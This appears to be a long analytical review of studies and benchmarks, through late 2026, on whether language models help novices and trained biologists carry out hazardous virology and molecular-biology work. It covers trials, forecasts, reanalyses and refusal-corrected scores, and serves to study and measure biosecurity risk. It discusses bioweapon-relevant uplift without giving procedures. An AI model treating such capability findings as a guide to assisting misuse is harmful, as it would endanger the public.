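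The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary for general readers, reports that biology PhD holders average 40–50%, but its chart shows a baseline of 38%. The full report uses 40–50% as an approximate range for the biology and chemistry tests together, so 38% is the correct figure for biology. A score 60% above that baseline is about 61%, rather than the 72% implied by a baseline of 45%.

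Some of the people who set these baselines were not laboratory scientists. UK AISI also accepted professionals with equivalent experience, giving four or more years of work in biosecurity policy as an example. Such a person may know the field well without having practised the laboratory techniques that some questions cover. This could make the baseline too low for judging whether models match experienced laboratory workers.

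The troubleshooting results are closer to practical work. A model first outperformed experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model UK AISI tested did. The best scored almost 90% higher than the biology experts' 44%, or a little over 80%. The timing agrees well with SecureBio's finding that models could probably outscore a typical virologist by mid-2024. Each organisation wrote its own questions, so a flaw in one test is less likely to explain the result.

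UK AISI also tested whether models could give advice about photographs from the laboratory. It based the questions on problems a novice would meet and worded them as a novice might, which addresses one weakness of tests that start from an expert's description of the fault. Models did much worse than experts until mid-2025, when the best began to beat human baselines of 42% to 64% on three sets of questions. However, the test did not involve real novices, who might photograph the wrong thing or not notice a problem at all.

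Forecasters had little chance to learn from these results as they came in, because until December 2025 UK AISI had shared them mainly within government and with AI companies. When the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents predicted that models would match the best expert teams at virology troubleshooting only after 2030, UK AISI had probably already seen models beat individual experts on its own troubleshooting questions. Nobody published forecasts of UK AISI's scores beforehand, so the scores can't be counted as surprises.

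In another study, people without a scientific background wrote a plan for a difficult virology procedure, using either a leading model or the internet alone. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is much stronger evidence that models help with written work than the studies of 2023 and 2024 found. But Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described the result as "almost five times more likely", which is correct only if success is very rare. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the same odds ratio can correspond to quite different increases in the chance of success.

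| Success with the internet alone | Success with a model | How many times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

UK AISI did not publish the two groups' success rates, so readers can't tell which row is closest to the truth. If the rate rose from 5% to 20%, most novices would still produce an unworkable plan with a model's help, but a rise from 50% to 82% would mean that many could produce a workable one without it.

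Transformer also wrote that UK AISI had tested this ability in a real laboratory, but the institute's own account is narrower. In late 2024, models first produced plans that its graders scored as feasible. The institute then tested selected model-written plans in a laboratory to check that the scores were realistic, but did not report doing the same with the novices' plans. The laboratory tests show that some of the models' instructions can work, but not how often.

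UK AISI ran laboratory studies with novices and reported that they "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. It didn't give success rates, the number of participants or results for people without a model, so readers can't estimate uplift from the statement. It added that participants who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The model's advice may have helped them, but more determined participants might also have asked more questions and been more likely to succeed anyway.

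## Summer 2025 to late 2026: a laboratory trial that fell short of the forecasts

In February 2026 the nonprofit Active Site published the results of a randomised trial it had run the previous summer, comparing the laboratory success rates of novices with and without models. UK AISI's report had lacked this comparison. Novices with the best models of mid-2025 completed the main tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet. The median forecaster had expected success rates of 27% with models and 12% without.

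The trial is the clearest case so far of models helping people less than forecasters predicted. But so few participants finished the main tasks that it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. A reanalysis in November 2026 also found that many participants who seemed to have failed for lack of manual skill had been following a plan that could not have worked.

### From ten participants to 153

Earlier public studies of novices doing laboratory work were small or short. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five used OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five used only the internet.

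Three of the five people with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people with o1 had succeeded. The paper gives the total for the internet group as three, but its description of the two attempts accounts for only two successes. Specialists helped anyone who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups.

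The researchers' observations were the more useful part of the pilot. Participants said o1's answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed the work down. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that used video and sound had repeatedly given people instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies would usually be too small for significance tests and should therefore concentrate on how a model helps or misleads people.

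Active Site's trial was large enough to attempt both. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Those who took a test of nonverbal reasoning averaged about 115, compared with a general average of 100. The participants were new to laboratory work but would probably learn it faster than most people.

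An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The model group could choose among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, without the filters that normally block hazardous answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before the assignment. Active Site blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search results, and nobody in either group could email or message anyone for help.

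Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours, in a fully equipped laboratory. They warmed up by measuring small volumes of liquid. Three core tasks followed: keeping cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot copy itself. These three tasks stand in for the main stages of making a virus in a laboratory. In the final task, participants measured the amount of RNA in a sample. Active Site told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

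The trial was easier than an independent project in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. It was harder in others, because participants worked alone, had no mentor and could not study the subject outside their sessions.

One of the trial's senior authors wrote for METR that setting it up took four people more than a year. The author puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and considers a shortage of people who can run such trials a bigger obstacle than money. Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running, but participants could use only those from the three chosen companies.

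### What the novices achieved

Active Site's preregistered main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial found no evidence that models helped people complete all three tasks (p = 0.759).

The results for the separate tasks were somewhat better for the models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, lists all five.

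| Task | Internet alone | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The p-value was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

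These results are suggestive, but each p-value comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would roughly double it. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each one measures a different skill. With four separate tasks, the correction OpenAI used in its 2024 trial would have required a p-value below about 0.0125, and the cell culture result does not meet that threshold even among the regular attenders.

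Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so the results for one task help to estimate the effect on another, and it allows for differences in ability between participants. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. If the assumptions of the analysis are correct, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that language models help at all.

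Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a result they had planned. Much of its information must also come from the warm-up and cell culture tasks, where successes were common and the ratio therefore can't be very large. When 78% of people succeed without a model, even a perfect model could raise the success rate by a factor of only 1.28.

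The model group also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and more people with models than without completed every step except the last one in assembling DNA. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps overlap. Everyone who reached the fourth step of a task had also passed the first three, so a few extra people who got started could put the model group ahead at several steps. Hong and colleagues also analysed how far each person got, and estimated the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

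So models probably helped these novices begin tasks and get further with them. That could matter to someone with more than eight weeks, since a person who reaches the late steps has a better chance of eventually finishing. But it could matter very little if the last steps are the hardest and a model doesn't help with them.

### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people in the trial completed the three core tasks. If two more people in the model group had done so, that group would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% to 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

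Active Site had planned for many more completions, assuming from pilot work that 18.8% of people would finish without models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people in each group would then have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the rate to roughly 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. By a standard approximation, a trial with such a low success rate would need around 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

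Romero-Severson and colleagues had recommended choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without a model, so that any help is easy to see. That works only if a fair number of people can complete the task with a model. Active Site's three tasks together were too hard for nearly everyone, so a useful model and a useless one would have produced similar totals.

The trial still rules out a large absolute effect. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better. Models may have doubled these novices' small chance of success, but they did not enable a quarter of the novices to finish in eight weeks.

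Success was also concentrated in a few people. In the internet group, 14 people assembled the DNA correctly and nine produced the virus. If the two outcomes were independent, one or two people would have been expected to do both, but at least five did. People who scored higher on the reasoning test were also more likely to succeed at cell culture. In RAND's planning study, too, a team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot.

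### What forecasters expected

Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025. Before the results came in, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. The table gives the median forecasts and the assumptions Active Site had used to plan the trial.

| | Internet alone | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
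| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Active Site's planning assumptions | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The medians of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. All the groups expected models to help and overestimated how well the novices would do, with or without models.

The error in the forecast for unaided novices may be partly due to chance. With five successes among 76 people, the true success rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 3% to 14%, which includes the overall forecast of 12%. The virologists' forecast of 30% was clearly too high. They knew the work best, and may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner or pictured a beginner who could ask someone for help.

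Chance can't explain why the forecasts for novices with models were too high. Four of the 77 people in that group succeeded, which suggests a true success rate between about 2% and 13%. That range excludes the overall forecast of 27% and the virologists' 40%, and narrowly excludes the superforecasters' 16%.

But whether forecasters were wrong about uplift depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. They expected a gain of about 15 percentage points, well outside the trial's interval for the difference. They also expected the success rate to rise by a factor of about 2.3, which is inside the interval for the ratio. A resolution rule based on the difference would count the forecast as a miss, but one based on the ratio would leave it unresolved.

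The ranking of the groups also depends on the measure. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the results on both success rates, but their medians imply the smallest relative gain, about 1.3 times. Hong and colleagues' statistical model gives almost the same figure for the core tasks (1.32 times, interval 0.69 to 2.35). The agreement could be luck, and the ratio of two medians is not the same as the median of the virologists' individual ratios. Still, this trial doesn't show that virologists have the most exaggerated view of what models can do.

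The differences between the groups are uncertain. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, the p-values were 0.065 for novices with models and 0.179 for novices without. Neither comparison between superforecasters and experts came close to significance. Parry and colleagues also resampled the forecasts many times to see how much the ranking depended on particular people, and the order of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples. The superforecasters were probably more accurate than the virologists, but the evidence comes from only 17 virologists and a single trial.

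Requiring success on all three tasks made moderate errors on each task look large in relative terms. As an illustration, suppose the tasks were equally hard and independent, which they were not. A forecast of 12% for all three would then mean about 49% for each one, and the actual 6.6% would mean about 40%. A forecaster who was 9 points too high on each task would therefore forecast nearly double the true figure for all three. The error is larger by either measure for novices with models, since the forecast of 27% corresponds to about 65% on each task and the actual 5.2% to about 37%.

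o3's score on the Virology Capabilities Test, public since April, may also have led forecasters who had underestimated it to raise their other expectations of models. The METR author thinks the trial suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks alone. Hong and colleagues mention that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects more generally, as they did on average in a review of 100 social science projects.

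Forecasters lowered their median estimate of epidemic risk slightly after the trial fell short of their forecasts, but they still expected novices with models to do better in later trials.

Active Site's planning assumptions were further from the result than the forecasters' overall medians. It was nearly right about cell culture, assuming that 53% of unaided novices would succeed when 55% did. Its worst error was on DNA assembly, where it assumed that 58.5% would succeed without models and 85.5% with them, the largest benefit it expected on any core task. The actual rates were 18% and 16%. Part of this task is done entirely on a computer, where a language model should have been most useful.

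### The models' mistakes

Hong and colleagues had already seen in the participants' conversations that models gave workable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often recommended the wrong components for the DNA task. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than those without, but asked for the right ones at about the same rate.

In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which reconstructed what people in the model group had done at one planning step, choosing which of the supplied components to use. Sixty people had got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 went on to succeed at the task, so it looked as if the other 44 had known what to do but failed at the physical work.

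Many of the 56, however, had requested several components, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks for what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used a wrong combination. Another four had the right components but combined them in a way that could not work. That left 29 with a workable choice.

| | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
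| People with a workable choice | 56 | 29 |
| People who succeeded at the task | 12 | 12 |
| Apparent success rate at the hands-on step | 21% | 41% |

According to the recount, many of the failures previously attributed to the novices' poor manual skill came from the advice they had received. Of the 48 people who requested materials and did not succeed, 31 had an unworkable plan in their last attempt, which manual skill could not have fixed. The other 17 had a workable plan, but some of them may have received bad advice at a later step.

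The 41% figure is an upper bound on the share of the 60 who would have succeeded if all of them had started with a workable choice and had the same help afterwards. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the people with wrong plans would also have made mistakes in the laboratory. They may well have made more than the others, since a person careful enough to notice a model's error is probably also careful with a pipette. Using each person's last attempt also raises the figure, because someone who began with a workable choice, failed because of a manual error and then switched to a wrong choice counts as a planning failure.

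Twelve of the 60 people completed the task. If everyone had made a workable choice, the total would have depended on how often the 31 people with wrong plans then succeeded. If they had matched the others' rate of 41%, about 25 people would have completed the task. If they had succeeded half as often, the total would have been about 18, and if none of them had succeeded, it would still have been 12.

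Better advice at this step would not have brought the main result up to the median forecast of 27%. Only 14 of the 77 people with models produced the virus, which was a separate core task, so at most 18% could have completed all three core tasks. That is close to the superforecasters' forecast of 16%. This limit assumes that nothing else changed, but people who finished the DNA task sooner would have had more time for the virus, and better models might also have helped them produce it.

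The mistakes, however, make the trial a poor guide to later models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential errors they found, and handle badly written requests better. If the obstacle had been manual, it might have remained however good the models became, but developers can correct wrong advice.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the participants didn't notice the advice was wrong because novices lack the background to recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. A beginner may spend a week on a poor suggestion that an expert could ignore. This helps to explain how o3 could outscore most virologists on written troubleshooting and still be of little use to someone who had never seen a healthy culture. It also fits the results of a separate on-screen trial, where models of the same generation substantially improved novices' answers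 to biology problems but nobody had to carry out the advice.

Participants may also not have used the models as well as they could have. They sent an average of 23 requests a day, but total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% never uploaded a photograph. Hong and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write that people who used models more did not do better. For cell culture, their best estimate was that heavier users had higher odds of success, but it was too uncertain to support a conclusion either way. It therefore doesn't contradict UK AISI's finding that novices who used a model more were more likely to succeed.

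Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think the models had helped them less than they had believed in the second week. Participants without models became more convinced that one would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The comparison group therefore already had a good source of practical demonstrations, which left less for a model to add.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

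The trial revived an argument about whether inexperience protects against biological misuse. Some commentators took the result as proof that a lack of practical know-how is a barrier, and others replied that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough.

The case for a strong barrier rests partly on history. Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* introduces one of its best-known advocates, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University. She has written about states and terrorist groups that tried to acquire biological weapons and struggled with organisation and tacit knowledge. If groups with money and staff struggled, an individual with a chatbot would probably struggle too. Users also need to adapt written instructions to their own laboratory, because equipment and supplies vary.

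Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill includes muscle memory and a trained eye, which people acquire from a mentor who works beside them, not by reading. On this view, even a model trained on everything written about a technique would lack much of what a good technician knows. An article from the University of Cambridge adds that developing a weapon requires repeated real-world testing, so advances in computer-based design still leave a bottleneck where physical work begins. The article predicts that AI's usefulness will depend on the stage of the work and on what the people involved can already do.

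SecureBio set out the opposing case in October 2026, nine days before the reanalysis. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to recognise common problems takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose a failure nobody has documented takes years. They say that people who call tacit knowledge a barrier usually mean this last ability, but apply the conclusion to laboratory work in general. They hold that the simplest forms of misuse would need only basic skills.

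As evidence that basic skills are within reach, Jia and colleagues note that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year, some still at school, take part in an international competition to engineer biological systems. This shows that many people can learn laboratory work. It is weaker evidence about a person working alone, because students have teachers, and Olvera argues that teachers matter. The degree figures are more relevant to a different worry, that many people already have the skills and would not need a model to teach them.

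Brent and McKelvey likewise argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier gives a false sense of security, and cite a past attacker who managed complex chemical work. One success shows that determination can sometimes make up for missing expertise, but not how often it does. People who try and fail tend to leave no record. Chemistry may also be a poor guide to work with living cells.

The trial's results partly support each side. About four in five participants passed the warm-up, and half of the internet group did so within roughly three days. More than half of the people without a model then learned cell culture with no one to teach them. Hong and colleagues see this as a challenge to the belief that sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye require a mentor. The popularity of YouTube suggests that video may have helped, since it can fairly easily show skills that are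 hard to put into words.

However, fewer than one in five people in either group completed each of the other core tasks, even though someone else had equipped and stocked the laboratory. Faulty plans now seem to have caused many of the failures in the DNA task, at least among people with models, so the low completion rates are weaker evidence for a manual barrier than they appeared before the reanalysis. The reanalysis does not cover the virus task, where success was also rare and the mistakes may have been manual.

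SecureBio was not a neutral party when it published the recount, and Mak is an author of both pieces. But the central finding is about which components people wrote down in their notebooks, so it doesn't depend on anyone's view of tacit knowledge. The interpretation is more open to dispute, because a sceptic could reply that knowing when to distrust a plausible plan is itself tacit knowledge, the expert kind that Jia and colleagues agree takes years to acquire. On that view, the novices failed for lack of judgement even when their manual technique was not at fault. A more reliable model would reduce the need for such judgement, so the sceptic's point matters less as models improve.

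*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still describes limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for people without training, and calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed. It adds that the benefit may depend on what users already know, and that AI may help experts move into a neighbouring field. Active Site's trial could not test this because it excluded anyone with relevant experience.

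The trial also lasted only eight weeks. Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner needs weeks to months to learn to run a whole procedure in order without missing steps. Many participants who ran out of time may therefore have been learning at about the expected speed, and the trial can't show how many would have succeeded with another two months.

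## 2026: newer models, expert trials and current scores

Active Site's novices may have failed partly because they couldn't tell good advice from bad. Another trial, in February 2026, made this easier to study because participants only had to submit answers, which researchers could compare with the models' own. Anthropic later tested trained biologists in a similar way. By the end of the year, the best models scored almost three times as high as specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but they did poorly on newer benchmarks that tested choosing the next experiment.

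### Novices at a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Scale AI ran with SecureBio entirely on computers. In one small group, ten people with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. In the other, 47 people who had studied science or engineering and could program did longer computing tasks, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Each of them usually did one task, either with models or without. People with models could choose among several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

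The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and people with models did better on seven of them. Zhang and colleagues report that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, like the one in UK AISI's planning study. The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. The effect is large by either measure, and the confidence interval is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

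The ratio depends partly on the choice of questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models. SecureBio had removed every question that non-experts could answer with a web search, so the internet-only group was bound to do badly, and it scored barely above the roughly 3% expected from random guessing. On questions that a search engine could help with, that group would have scored higher and the ratio would probably have been smaller.

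Strict scoring also magnifies the difference, as it did with o3's lead over specialists. But when Zhang and colleagues counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct, people with models still did better at every point the researchers checked.

The exception among the eight was a long virology task, on which people without models averaged 58.2% and people with them averaged 53.4%. The organisers had supplied a key reference paper, so participants had little to search for and mostly had to interpret the paper. The organisers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result harder to interpret.

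Novices with models outscored specialists on three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline. On the virology test, the specialists averaged 22.2%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and no language model. The comparison therefore measures what a novice and a model can produce together, not whether the novices understood the answers.

Most of the evidence about written questions comes from ten people. Each worked under both conditions, so differences in ability can't easily explain the benefit, but another ten novices might have gained considerably more or less. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which would make them better than average at using the models.

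### Why novices did worse than the models alone

Even these users often got less out of the models than the models could produce without them.

| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

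On the molecular biology test, novices would have scored almost twice as high if they had pasted each question into the best model and copied its answer. This is a demanding comparison, because participants had no way to know which model was best. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which was released halfway through the trial.

Novices beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps especially on open-ended problems. Another possible explanation is that the exam's questions were available online. A few participants found them there, so the researchers stopped collecting answers early.

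The virology scores give a rough idea of how much advice went unused. SecureBio had measured o3 at 43.8% on the full test. A group of novices would score 27.7% if they submitted o3's answers to 58% of the questions and their unaided answers to the rest. The real participants used several models and did not work this way, but the figure suggests that they missed a large part of the available benefit.

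One reason may be that they second-guessed correct answers. Zhang and colleagues found that 83.1% of people with models tried to verify the models' answers, and that about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. These percentages fit a total of 77, but the trial had only 57 participants, so the researchers probably counted some people more than once. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This is only a correlation, and people may have deferred more on questions where the models gave clearer answers.

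The novices were poor judges of whether their answers were right, though models improved their judgment. When participants said they were 100% confident, those with models averaged about 45% accuracy, compared with about 35% for those without.

Participants also seem to have misjudged what helped them. They most often named explanations and finding information as the most useful help, and only 12% named detecting errors. But the researchers found a large rise in the correction of major errors, and no significant change in how often participants explained or researched things for themselves. This finding is tentative because a language model classified the written responses.

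Refusals probably weren't the main problem, since participants gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards in 89.6% of cases. The phrase in the paper's abstract, "reported little difficulty", is a stronger claim, because some participants may have had trouble without mentioning it.

Novices cannot safely trust everything the models say, since even the best model got about half the questions wrong on the molecular biology test. Following bad advice in a laboratory can ruin a project, as Active Site's participants found, whereas ignoring good advice on a computer-based test only loses marks on a question. Users need some of the expertise they lack to know which advice to accept.

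The gap between assisted novices and models alone could be larger in practice than in this trial, because a novice in a laboratory has no prewritten question to copy into a model. The gap could shrink if models become better at prompting users for missing details or do more of the work as agents.

### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic's 2026 trials tested people who already had much of that expertise. Participants had PhD-level biology training but no background in weapons or biodefence. Anthropic reported the trials in the system card (the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview.

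In the first trial, they wrote a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that scientists had already published. Graders used a 96-point scale and looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail.

| Group | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
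| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Participants with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet. An outside summary of the system card, *Section 2*, gives average scores as a fraction of total points, from 0.27 for a control group to 0.68 for the agents. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and all but two participants had at least four critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable.

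The trial is weak evidence about how fast models are improving. The group with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than the earlier group with the older Opus 4.5. The earlier group had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours, which could explain the difference. One or two unusually good or bad participants could also explain it, because the groups were so small. Unusual participants could also account for part of the apparent improvement from 6.6 to 4.3.

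Working alone as an agent, Mythos Preview did about as well as biologists who had its help, and all five of its protocols scored at or above that group's median. As in the novice trial, there was little sign that people improved on what the model could do alone. Five runs are too few to be conclusive, but PhD-level training evidently didn't help participants find most of the errors.

In a separate trial, Anthropic gave ten biologists a harder assignment. They had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a scenario for a catastrophic biological threat, and outside experts graded the plans. The graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. Even the best plans had technical gaps that specialists could identify. The graders found the results similar to those for earlier models.

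This second trial had no comparison group, so the graders had to estimate how much the model had contributed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. This is a particular problem for non-specialists, who are more likely to start with a bad idea and less likely to notice when a model builds on it.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to work with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant that the model gave specific information and saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, for help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and nobody gave it a 4. Several specialists thought the model was most helpful in the areas a user knew least about, though one of them warned that this impression might partly reflect how hard it is to spot errors outside one's own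 field.

The model did much better on a self-contained computing task. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, asked it to predict and design the function of biological sequences. The company had previously given the same problem to 57 specialists, mostly to test talent in the American job market. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to nearly match the leading participants. The task had a clear target, and a computer could score the answers against measured results. In the planning trials, the model had to judge which of many plausible approaches would work, and the experts found it weakest at this.

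### SecureBio's scores for GPT-6.2 Astra

Models' scores on written troubleshooting tests mostly kept rising. In its December 2026 assessment, SecureBio found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 43.8% for o3 in April 2025 and an expert baseline of about 22%. Anthropic had measured 57.4% for Mythos Preview on the questions that include images, up from 48.3% for Opus 4.6.

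SecureBio also revised the test to make it harder to answer through shortcuts, such as clues in the wording of the options, and GPT-6.2 Astra again scored about 61%. Scores should have fallen if models had relied heavily on such clues in the original, so the similar results suggest that they did not, unless the revised questions were easier in some other way.

The new model scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on both versions of the test. That gain is small, about as large as the spread among variants of a single model. SecureBio tested four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards but the same underlying model, and they scored from about 59% to 62% on the original test.

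In SecureBio's other knowledge tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than earlier models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but worse on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and on World-Class Biology, which covers highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio described these as mixed changes "rather than a distinct step change". In June, by contrast, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, had scored higher than any previously tested model on three benchmarks.

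GPT-6.2 Astra did well on ReproBAIT, SecureBio's test of whether agents can rebuild published AI tools for biology. A version without biological safeguards reached 77.9% to 106.6% of the reference performance, depending on the task. A score above 100% means the rebuilt tool outperformed the published baseline. The knowledge scores alone would give a poor idea of what the model could do as an agent, since they hardly changed.

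SecureBio calls its knowledge scores refusal-corrected because they leave out refused questions. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, refuses 20 and answers 48 of the other 80 correctly. Its refusal-corrected score is 60%, but it would be 48% if refusals counted as wrong answers. If the model had answered all 100 questions, its score could have been from 48% to 68%.

The corrected score overstates the help an ordinary user would get, because that user would get no answer to the refused questions. It can also overstate or understate the model's ability if the refused questions are unusually hard or easy. This second error was probably small for GPT-6.2 Astra, since versions with different safeguards got similar scores.

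### Deciding what to do next

A model that scores high on these tests may still do poorly at ordinary laboratory work, which rarely comes as a clear question with a single agreed answer. On November 6, 2026, OpenAI introduced the BioBasicsBench benchmark to test models on such work. OpenAI explains in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that existing benchmarks often use charts and images that scientists selected for publication. These tend to be clean, while everyday experiments produce failures, unclear images and conflicting observations.

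BioBasicsBench contains 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, including microscope images, photographs of bacterial colonies and instrument readings. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI took the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, an enzyme design company. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but that models still fell short in some respects.

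This is closer than the Virology Capabilities Test to the situation of Active Site's participants, who had to interpret whatever their own experiments produced. But the tasks still start with data that someone competent has collected.

After interpreting a result, researchers have to decide what to do about it. Agents did badly at this in *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark from the company Gamow Labs that is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench. The benchmark consists of 20 decisions from real records in drug discovery and genomics. An agent receives the records that existed when a laboratory had to decide, but not what the laboratory concluded. The agent has to commit to a next step, and Reilly and colleagues score it against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

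GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other three agents met between 18.4% and 29.6%. Agents met 47% of the criteria that involved identifying what something was, but only 21% of those that involved choosing, committing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

A score of 41% does not show that agents are much worse than scientists, because Gamow Labs' account of the results gives no human score. The criteria treat one laboratory's choices as the right answers, though it may have had other good options, and experienced researchers from outside the project might also have disagreed with many of its decisions. Gamow Labs also rewrote tasks that a model could pass easily, which lowers scores. It sells this kind of data to AI developers, so it gains if the benchmark reveals a weakness they want to fix.

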